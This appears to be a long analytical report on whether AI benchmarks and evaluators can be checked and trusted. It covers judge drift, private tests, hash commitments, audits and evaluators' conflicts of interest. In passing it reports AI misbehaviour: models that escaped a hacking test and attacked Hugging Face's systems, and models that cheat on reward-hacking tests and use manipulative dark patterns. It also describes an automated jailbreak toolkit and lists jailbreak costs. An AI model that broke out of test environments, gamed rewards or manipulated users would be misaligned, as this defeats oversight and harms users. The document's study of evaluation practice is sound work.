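The researchers also rescored saved replies from the 37 models in HELM, whose toxicity ranking was then only about six months old. Scores changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes of rank, since a model's rank can change when other models' scores do. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because the share of its replies that Perspective rated toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

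Comparisons between papers were affected more. UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, had a published score of 33.2% on a measure that takes the most toxic of 25 replies to each prompt. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same replies a few months later, they got 23.6%. If another team had scored an equally good method in 2023 and compared it with UDDIA's published score, their method would have looked almost ten points better.

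People could discover this because other researchers had saved and published their models' replies. Perspective was also less closed than a private judge, because outsiders could send it any text. Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain it, since slurs and coded language change, and an early version rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. But Jigsaw could have numbered the versions and kept the old ones available.

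Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another one. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive can't be used to score a new model's replies, so after the shutdown nobody will be able to add a model to an old ranking on equal terms.

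Jigsaw never charged for Perspective, so its case is evidence about closed judges rather than about selling tests. Paying customers might have kept the service running longer. However, a company that sells tests can also retrain its judge or go out of business, and if the judge was private, outsiders will have no scores of their own to compare.

### How much a judge's mistakes matter

Even an automated judge that never changes can have high error rates on difficult material. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests models with prompts designed to bypass their safety training. Its judge rated 16.4% of hazardous replies as safe and 37.9% of safe replies as hazardous. This judge was still the best-balanced of the candidates MLCommons tried.

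If a model gives 100 hazardous replies out of 1,000, a judge with such error rates catches about 84 of them and wrongly flags about 341 of the 900 safe ones. The reported violation rate is then 42%, when the true rate is 10%. A second model with a true rate of 20% gets a reported rate of 47%, which is only 1.1 times as high even though the model gives hazardous replies twice as often.

MLCommons warns against reading the rates as precise estimates and relies on relative grading, as in AILuminate, to offset part of the error. In the example, relative grading would rank the two models correctly but hide most of the difference between them. The example assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every model, which may not be true.

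MLCommons published these error rates, and any evaluator with a private judge could do the same. Outsiders would still want some of the replies and verdicts to check the rates themselves.

### IB², a ranking that readers can't check

In September 2026 Iterate.ai, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, published a ranking of eleven third-party systems, several of them sold by its competitors. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) describes the test behind the ranking, the Iterate Business Intelligence Benchmark (abbreviated IBIB in the code repository). The test measures office work rather than safety, with 128 tasks on documents, spreadsheets, charts, software tools and databases. A program scores each answer against fixed requirements, 987 in all.

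The tasks, answer keys and detailed run records are all private, which blocks the first three checks. The paper admits that "a private corpus is unfalsifiable by the reader", cites Bansal and Maini on the risks, and says that its own safeguards don't sufficiently answer the objection. Its three authors all work for Iterate.ai, which built the test to decide when its own products were ready for release. They left those products out of the ranking, but note that this doesn't remove the possible bias, because the company designed the tasks around its own systems.

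Cost would hardly stop anyone from repeating the test. Running the models on every task for all eleven systems cost Iterate.ai $245.99.

The fourth check is still possible because the company is releasing the method, the request formats and the verification code. Another group could apply them to its own tasks, and Stenstrom and colleagues suggest trying them on someone else's public benchmark. They also publish results that weaken their own ranking. Four of the seven task groups no longer separate the best systems, and the leader is ahead by 0.97 points, with an uncertainty interval 6.4 points wide. Readers who believe the company's numbers can learn a lot from these disclosures, but they cannot check whether an answer key is wrong.

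### Errors that outsiders found

Outsiders found a serious flaw in TruthfulQA, an open benchmark on popular falsehoods, by reading its items. One multiple-choice question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Two of the four options, smoking weed and smoking marijuana, mean the same thing. Since only one option can be correct, a test-taker can rule out both without knowing anything about the song.

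In January 2025, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple tricks of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. A working version answered about two-thirds of them correctly, still far better than guessing.

The benchmark's creators responded with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, in which each question has one correct and one incorrect answer of similar length and form. They compared models on both versions. If models had been exploiting the extra options, they should have done better on the old version, but nearly all did better on the new one. The creators concluded that past results were probably valid. Because the benchmark was open, outsiders could find the flaw, and everyone could see that it had done little damage to results so far.

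The repair may be incomplete. *Judging by the cover*, a later audit of TruthfulQA, found that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, so a model can still score somewhat higher by favoring answers that start with "No".

Outsiders have also corrected labels in open safety datasets. *CourtGuard* (2026) used an AI system to find texts that seemed to violate MLCommons' or OpenAI's safety policies but were not labeled as violations. The researchers changed a label only if three human reviewers all agreed, and report changing 14.7% in BeaverTails and 14.4% in ToxicChat. Some of the original labels may have been right under the policies that the annotators followed, so the figures may include changes of definition as well as mistakes. Because the data is open, a skeptical reader can at least check the disputed cases.

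FrontierMath, a mostly private set of very hard mathematics problems, is a useful contrast. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released a month later, addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had advertised a model with its FrontierMath score at the end of 2024. Some of the errors may therefore have affected published results for about 18 months.

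Epoch AI deserves credit for looking for errors and publishing such an embarrassing number. The owner of a private test can evidently correct it. But only twelve of the 338 remaining problems are public, so everyone else had to wait for Epoch AI to check the rest. Keeping problems private removes the chance that an outsider will notice an error first. Open benchmarks aren't necessarily repaired faster, though, since TruthfulQA had been public for more than three years before its new version appeared.

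### What openness doesn't fix

An outsider who has every item in an open benchmark may still fail to reproduce a score. Stenstrom and colleagues ran the same model weights on all their tasks through three hosting companies and got 26, 62 and 68 points out of 100. The first company, DeepInfra, accepted at most four images per request, although some tasks needed thirteen. The second, CoreWeave, cut replies off at 32,768 tokens while advertising a limit eight times as high. Iterate.ai doesn't name the third because that company's terms of service prohibit benchmarking. Each was tested only once, so the six-point gap between the last two could partly be chance, but the 36-point gap between the first two surely isn't.

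Outsiders can run an openly available model on their own machines and choose its numerical precision and the software that serves it. With a closed model, they can't control these settings, and the developer can change the model without changing its name, or withdraw it. For example, nobody can reproduce DecodingTrust's main results without the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though anyone can run the benchmark.

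Changes to an evaluation harness can also make old and new scores incomparable. EleutherAI's widely used open harness gives each task a version number, which contributors raise whenever they make such a change. Hartmann and colleagues recommend this practice as a model for other measuring tools. For benchmarks that depend on an outside judge, Pozzobon and colleagues suggest a similarly simple check, which is to rescore a fixed set of texts whenever a new model joins the ranking. If those scores change, the judge has changed, and all the older models need rescoring too.

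An evaluator with private items can also keep version numbers and saved replies, and share them at least with someone it trusts.

### Public samples and delayed release

The simplest remedy for a closed test is to publish some of the items, as Scale AI did with FORTRESS. The evaluator can then no longer use those items as secret questions, and replacing them is expensive if each one takes an expert several days to write.

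Even a small sample can expose a badly flawed test. If 42% of the items have errors, a random sample of twelve has a 99.9% chance of including at least one flawed item. If only 5% have errors, the chance falls to 46%. Readers must also be able to recognize an error, which few people can do with research-level mathematics.

These figures apply only if the evaluator chose at random. An owner who picks examples for the public will pick good ones and check them first. Iterate.ai's samples are further removed from the test, since the company wrote them for publication. They show what the tasks look like but provide no evidence about errors in the real ones.

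Under delayed release, the evaluator publishes each retired test item with its answer key, the models' replies and the judge's verdicts. Outsiders can then inspect the item and rescore the replies, though perhaps a year after customers relied on the result. Until then, they have to trust that the items still in use are as good as the retired ones and that the evaluator will keep to its schedule. The main burden on the evaluator is writing replacements. Some safety items, such as attacks that still work, may be too dangerous to publish even after they are retired.

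### A hash published in advance

Delayed release lets an evaluator cheat by quietly improving a bad item before publishing it. A hash prevents this. It is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code.

Suppose a company's secret safety test consists of one item: "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog".

1. Before testing any models, the company publishes the item's hash. Under SHA-256, a common formula, it begins d7a8fbb307d78094.
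2. The company runs the test and publishes the scores but keeps the sentence secret.
3. After retiring the item, it publishes the sentence. Anyone can compute the hash and compare it with the one from step 1.

If the company had added even a period at the end, the hash would begin ef537f25c895bfa7. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash, so a match proves that the company already had this exact sentence when it published the code and did not change it afterward.

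The matching hash is no evidence that the item is a good test. This item is a typing exercise that contains every letter of the alphabet. Its hash matches, but it contains no harmful request and would be worthless as a safety test. The match also can't show that the company sent this item to the models, or that no developer had seen it beforehand.

If an evaluator publishes a hash of each test item, someone who guesses a short item can confirm the guess by hashing it. To prevent this, the evaluator should add a long random string to each item before hashing it and reveal the string later. A dishonest evaluator could also publish hashes of ten different tests and later reveal only the most convenient one, so outsiders need a complete list of the hashes it has published.

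Wohnig and colleagues propose that evaluators commit to their test items and answers by hashing each item separately, then later reveal a randomly selected subset. Hashing takes very little compute, and separate hashes let an evaluator reveal some items without revealing the rest. If a company secretly altered 50 of its 1,000 items after seeing the results, a random check of 50 would catch at least one altered item about 93% of the time. The company must not choose the subset itself, because it could choose only unaltered items.

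Iterate.ai also locks its tasks with SHA-256 and includes the hash in its published run plans. Since it doesn't plan to release the tasks, outsiders can see that two runs cite the same hash but can't check the hash against the tasks. For now, the lock mostly protects the company from its own undocumented changes to the tasks.

### Custody by a third party

A company that runs a closed test can give an independent organization a copy of the items, harness, judge and saved replies. The organization confirms that the copy is complete by reproducing a few published scores. It can then rerun the test when somebody disputes a result, and take over the test if the company stops maintaining it or closes.

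The nearest precedent is Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that started inside Meta and moved to MLCommons in 2022. That move transferred a working platform rather than secret test items. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective needed the same kind of transfer. They have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines before the shutdown, and they want three academic associations to set up a permanent body that could take custody of retired tools.

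Someone has to pay for the custodian's staff and computers for as long as people cite the results, and research grants usually end much sooner. Hartmann and colleagues say there is no durable way to fund this yet. Outsiders must also trust the custodian to guard the test items and report awkward findings. MLCommons is independent of any single company but not of the industry, because its coalition includes large technology companies.

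### Secure hardware

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to prove which test ran on which model without revealing either. It uses processors with a sealed area that even the machine's operator can't read. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer loads the model into the sealed area, and the evaluator loads the items, harness and judge.
2. The processor computes hashes of everything inside and runs the test.
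3. It signs the hashes and the scores with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. Outsiders check the signature and compare the hashes with ones that the developer and evaluator published earlier.

A valid signature shows that the scores came from the stated model and test, so the evaluator can't have swapped the items or invented a number. Google DeepMind's double-blind trial also kept the model secret from the evaluator and the prompts secret from the model's owner. The signed record adds evidence that third parties can verify.

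The method needs suitable hardware and a fair amount of engineering. The judge also has to fit inside the sealed area, since sending replies to an outside service would break the seal. Users have to trust the chip makers, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges, and this trust carries risk. The paper cites BadRAM, a practical attack on this kind of hardware. The signature covers only the model that the developer loaded, which may differ from the one it sells.

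Like a published hash, a signed record doesn't show whether the test items are good, since even a set of typing exercises would get a valid signature.

### Auditors who see everything

Someone has to read secret items to judge them while they are still in use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors deep access to confidential information at AI developers. Their proposal is meant for developers, but the same procedure would suit a testing company's private benchmark. The auditors would sign a nondisclosure agreement, read items they choose, compare the judge's verdicts with human ones, and rerun part of the test. The company would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted version.

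How much such an audit proves depends on how much access the auditors have. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the first, and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception.

Audits repeatedly require scarce experts, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the system. A conclusion about a fixed set of test items should stay valid for longer, although retraining the judge would require a new check. The public still can't test the conclusion and has to trust that the auditors were competent, saw everything relevant, and were free to publish unfavorable findings. That freedom is harder to ensure when the audited company pays for the audit.

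## Who pays the evaluator and which weaknesses get published

When outsiders can't check a test, they depend on the evaluator to report bad results as readily as good ones. An evaluator that relies on a developer for money or access has a reason to keep quiet about that developer's weaknesses. But exposing a striking flaw in a famous model is good publicity for an evaluator, especially one that sells the remedy. Contracts that let developers restrict publication are well documented, but cases of an evaluator burying a bad result to please a client are not.

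### When publishing a bad result pays

Suppose a testing company finds a serious flaw in a client's model and is legally free to publish it. If the company cares only about money, it will publish when

R > p(V + A)

Here R is the expected gain in reputation and new sales, and p is the chance that publication drives the client away. V is the profit the company expects from the client's future contracts. A is the value of the access the client provides, such as copies of unreleased models, which the company needs for its research and can mention to other customers. The figures below are invented.

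| | Small client | Large client |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from publishing (R) | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance that the client leaves (p) | 50% | 20% |
| Future contracts (V) | $50,000 | $3 million |
| Access (A) | $0 | $1 million |
| Expected loss, p(V + A) | $25,000 | $800,000 |
| More profitable choice | Publish | Keep quiet |

The flaw in the large client's model attracts three times as much attention as the flaw in the small client's, and the large client is less likely to leave if the company publishes it, but the company's expected loss is 32 times as high. The company would profit from publishing the small client's flaw even if that client were certain to leave, but it would profit from publishing the large client's only if the chance of losing the contract were below 7.5%.

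A company that sells guardrails may decide differently, because customers who read about the flaw may buy protection against it. If publishing brings in another $700,000 in guardrail sales, the total gain is $1 million and the company should publish.

Silence can be expensive too. If someone else finds the flaw and it emerges that the company knew, other customers may stop trusting its reports. With a chance q of exposure and a resulting loss D, the condition becomes

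R + qD > p(V + A)

If q is 10% and D is $6 million, the left side is $900,000, so publishing is again the better choice. If q is 2%, the left side falls to $420,000 and the company doesn't publish. Closed tests tend to lower q, since outsiders who can't rerun a test are less likely to discover what the evaluator left out.

The model leaves out conscience and law, and it reduces publication to a yes-or-no choice. In practice, an evaluator can warn the developer privately, wait for a fix, leave out the developer's name or describe a serious flaw in mild terms. Warning the developer privately before publishing is often best for the public as well, because attackers can also use published reports.

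### Five kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | What a bad result can bring | What publishing it can cost | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Papers, citations, press coverage | Research access, free credits, a future job | Too many striking failures, too few dull reassuring results |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Influence, donations | Access to unreleased models, some donations | Either direction, depending on donors and access |
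| Company paid by developers | Reputation, other customers | Contracts and access | Too few bad results about large clients |
| Company paid by buyers | Subscriptions | The value of selling the same result | Bad results reach only paying customers |
| Seller of guardrails | Sales of the remedy | Contracts, if developers are also customers | Too much attention to flaws that its product fixes |

Academics have the least to lose, since most have no contract with the developer. A nonprofit may charge nothing and still depend on the companies it tests. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, told Axios that developers give access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). In the formula, V is zero for such a group, but A may be most of what it has.

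A developer can use this power by limiting testers' access without cutting it off. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Chan attributes these problems to the voluntary arrangement. Haste could also explain them, but either way, a tester who wants more time next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

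Donations can create another dependence. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were unrestricted personal donations, and none of the money came from the companies themselves. Transluce gives funders no editorial control, and as of November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations. It bars staff from evaluating the systems of any developer in which they have a significant financial interest.

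Even so, Transluce is now assessing OpenAI after a year in which it received five times as much from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. This might make it too hard on OpenAI, too easy on Anthropic, or neither. Transluce publishes the figures, so readers can at least take possible bias into account.

Donors' beliefs may matter as much as who employs them. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on reducing AI risk. A donor who already thinks AI is very dangerous might be more impressed by an alarming result, which would push a nonprofit in the opposite direction from a paying client.

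A company that serves developers may hope to be acquired by one as well as to win its next contract. Goodfire sells tools for analyzing what happens inside a model, and in November 2026 it became one of OpenAI's outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks more like contract work because its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. The work may still be useful, and Goodfire's refusal suggests some independence from OpenAI, but a possible purchase of that size would make V enormous.

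Individual evaluators can have the same conflict. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman imagines a developer offering an evaluator a job at four times their salary during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman argues that even the field's new independence standard can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation.

Buyers have the opposite interest from developers, because they want to know about flaws before they sign a contract. An evaluator that works for buyers has little reason to protect a model's reputation, but it does have a reason to withhold its findings from anyone who hasn't paid. A hospital that pays might learn that a chatbot is dangerous while a nearby clinic that hasn't paid does not.

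### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. American investors used to pay for these ratings through subscriptions. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue corporate bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share the agencies' manuals without paying. Any evaluator that sells results to buyers faces the same risk.

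Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bonds can't explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

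S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where S&P had the most to earn, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had the most to gain from a generous rating. This fits the invented example, in which the company exposes the small client and protects the large one.

The higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, because an issuer that pays may also share more information. But better information doesn't obviously explain why the increase depended on fees. The study is good evidence that changing who pays can change how professionals judge the same thing, though it can't show how large the effect would be in AI testing. It could be larger there, because people may never find out that a private safety test was too lenient, whereas investors eventually find out which borrowers default.

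### Scale AI and the supplier as judge

Scale AI sells training data to developers and ranks their models on its private SEAL leaderboards. Bansal and Maini show that OpenAI and Cohere were Scale AI customers while the company was evaluating their models. In June 2025 Meta, one of the developers whose models Scale ranks, bought a 49% stake in the company for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta.

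Scale AI could deliberately favor its customers by testing what their models do well. It could also favor them unintentionally if the same experts write training answers for a model and later judge its replies, since they may prefer replies that resemble their own.

Bansal and Maini simulated this unintended bias using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as rival data suppliers. Each supplier answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers (model A) and another on Claude's (model B). Both copies replied to 805 new prompts, and each supplier judged which reply was better. The results include 803 votes from each judge.

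| Judge | Votes for model A | Votes for model B | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which supplied A's data | 407 | 396 | 1003 | 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which supplied B's data | 314 | 489 | 959 | 1040 |

Model A leads by 7 rating points when GPT-4o is the judge but trails by 81 when Claude is. Developers have boasted publicly about leads of 5 to 20 points, so the choice of judge could matter a great deal commercially.

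The paper also calculates a "self-bias" for each judge. It subtracts the rival judge's votes for a model from the supplier's own votes for it, then divides by the total votes that model received:

- GPT-4o: (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 93 / 721 = 12.9%
- Claude: (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 93 / 885 = 10.5%

Bansal and Maini conclude that both judges favor their own model and suggest that one may do so more strongly than the other. The experiment can't establish either claim. Each judge cast 803 votes, so every vote that model A lost went to model B, and both calculations use the same difference of 93 votes. The percentages differ only because model B was more popular overall.

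If model A deserved the 407 votes GPT-4o gave it, Claude's bias explains the whole gap, and if it deserved Claude's 314, GPT-4o's bias does. Both judges could also be somewhat biased, or they could have different tastes. The disagreement is too large to be chance, but identifying its cause would take more comparisons. People with no connection to either supplier could judge the same replies. Both judges could also compare two models trained on other suppliers' data. If they disagreed just as much there, favoritism toward models trained on their own suppliers' data would be a poor explanation.

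AI judges may also be a poor substitute for the human experts that Scale AI employs. Bansal and Maini say they don't see the effect in the SEAL rankings. Scale AI's dual role is well documented, but its effect on the rankings, though plausible, hasn't been demonstrated. Maini also had a related commercial interest, since the paper lists an affiliation with DatologyAI, which curates training data.

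Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring their business with developers. Readers of SEAL would have learned from it about the evaluator's business with OpenAI and Cohere. Other researchers could use such a statement to decide which comparisons to repeat, though it can't remove a bias.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI did withhold a developer's role as sponsor, though not a bad result, because of a contract with that developer. It introduced its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only around then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. In January 2025 a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known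 about OpenAI's role.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, replied that the agreement had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had promised verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI was preparing another set of problems and planned to withhold the solutions from OpenAI.

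There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the promise. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by choosing the model version that scores highest. Other developers didn't have this opportunity, and people who read about o3's score in December had no reason to suspect that OpenAI did.

In April 2025, Epoch AI reported that the public version of o3 scored about 10% in its own tests, an awkward result to publish about a sponsor's flagship model. OpenAI's figure could still be accurate, because the December model was different, used more computing power and faced a different selection of problems. Epoch AI also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose such arrangements publicly.

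OpenAI's funding evidently didn't stop Epoch AI from publishing a disappointing score, but it did delay disclosure of who had paid by several weeks. Contributors who would have refused to work for OpenAI therefore lost the chance to do so, and an apology couldn't restore it.

### Publication rights in testing contracts

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. Assessors may use their work for noncommercial research and publication, but they need OpenAI's written approval first. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpted clause doesn't limit the company's grounds for refusing approval.

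The definition of confidential information includes the outputs of any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. If an assessor finds that an early version of a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and OpenAI fixes the problem before launch, those replies remain confidential unless OpenAI agrees to their release, because the public never received that version. The same applies to a model that OpenAI never launches. The contract terms are confidential too, which could prevent an assessor from explaining to readers why something is missing.

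OpenAI has approved substantial reports under this system, and it cites METR's and Irregular's assessments of GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1 as examples. The published reports don't show what OpenAI asked the assessors to remove or whether it refused other reports.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. It says no payment depends on the results. This rule is valuable, but it covers only the current fee, not the future contracts that V stands for in the formula. A developer can pay in full for an unwelcome report and hire someone else next time.

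The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares developers' safety practices, describes an arrangement with similar publication terms. Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction, and the developer writes its own summary of their key findings. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, a nonprofit, are among the outside testers.

A developer can also be selective without restricting anyone. Gray Swan offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that accompanies a model's release. The developer decides which findings to cite. If it commissions five assessments and discusses the best two, all five evaluators may have been honest and readers will still get too favorable a picture. (Some software companies have gone further and banned customers from publishing test results at all, a practice with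 a long history in the security industry.)

These contracts are the best direct evidence about suppression. They show that developers can delay or prevent publication, but not how often they do. An evaluator that withheld a damaging report to keep a client would have strong reason to keep quiet about it, and so would the client, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that suppression is rare.

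### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September. Details had recently emerged about a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face's systems.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for full editorial control and public disclosure of the terms. It also says that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

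Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reported that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. That relationship is hard to reconcile with the signatories' rule about other significant business. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but the people responsible for the partnership would surely notice a damaging evaluation.

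The early evidence from Anthropic is mildly encouraging. In November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI, and led to calls for regulation. Anthropic may not have considered the finding unfavorable, since fast progress also impresses investors, but the report was unlikely to reassure regulators.

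OpenAI's version drew more criticism. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week project:

- OpenAI pays Transluce nothing but covers the cost of computing.
- OpenAI must approve the staff who take part.
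- Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and may request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation receives the complete findings.
- Transluce will report publicly which access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal models could matter most. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and a model with access to the company's own systems can do harm in that time. The board committee would know about any problem Transluce found, but the public wouldn't.

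Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

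Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential. They improve on the contract excerpts from 2025, in which the terms were confidential, because a reader who knows that OpenAI removed a piece of evidence can at least trust the conclusion less.

They help less if the evaluator never sees the evidence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

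OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised.

On 4 December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the project, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without the necessary access. Limiting access can suppress bad results more effectively than censorship, because an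 evaluator that can't reach a conclusion has none to publish. However, Apollo was free to complain publicly during the project, which few ordinary contractors would dare to do.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that developers largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing and what the public learns, so independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies. The researchers work for evaluation organizations and would benefit if such organizations had a larger role, but the terms at OpenAI fit their description.

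Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund for assessments. If the fund chose the evaluators, no single developer could threaten to take its contracts elsewhere, so V would drop out of the formula. A would remain because the developer would still control access to its models. Laws can help with access, and Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, but a developer that can choose its auditor may still look for a lenient one.

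### Bad results with developers' names attached

Evaluators do publish unfavorable results about powerful companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that automatically combined known tricks into new attacks and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models.

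FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. It then estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find one.

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for one that worked in every field; $24 for hacking alone |
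| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The costs apply to an unskilled attacker using FAR.AI's tools, so an expert might do better. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks and warns that a good result doesn't certify a model as safe. Still, it published a cost of $24 next to the name of one of the world's best-known AI companies. FAR.AI tests unreleased models, so publishing may have put its access at risk. It also stood to gain, because it launched the ranking together with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards that it hopes governments will use.

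Gray Swan is a more direct test of the suppression argument because it sells services to developers. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker lists the model and developer for every result. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs on the reward-hacking test and scored 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulative design). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, slightly more often than GPT-6.2 Astra. Their safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also failed in 1.4% to 3.3% of attempts.

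OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are known customers of Gray Swan, but Google may not be. In the headline of its funding announcement, Gray Swan claims the trust of "every major frontier lab", which would include Google, but a headline is weak evidence of a contract. If Google is a large customer, its results are a strong counterexample to suppression, but if it isn't, Gray Swan risked much less by publishing them.

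The tracker's front page lists each model's developer and links to an independence policy, but it doesn't mark which developers are customers. The day after the launch, Gray Swan added a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark, which suggests that Meta had some part in the test. Readers who want to compare the results with Gray Swan's business relationships have to gather the information from separate pages.

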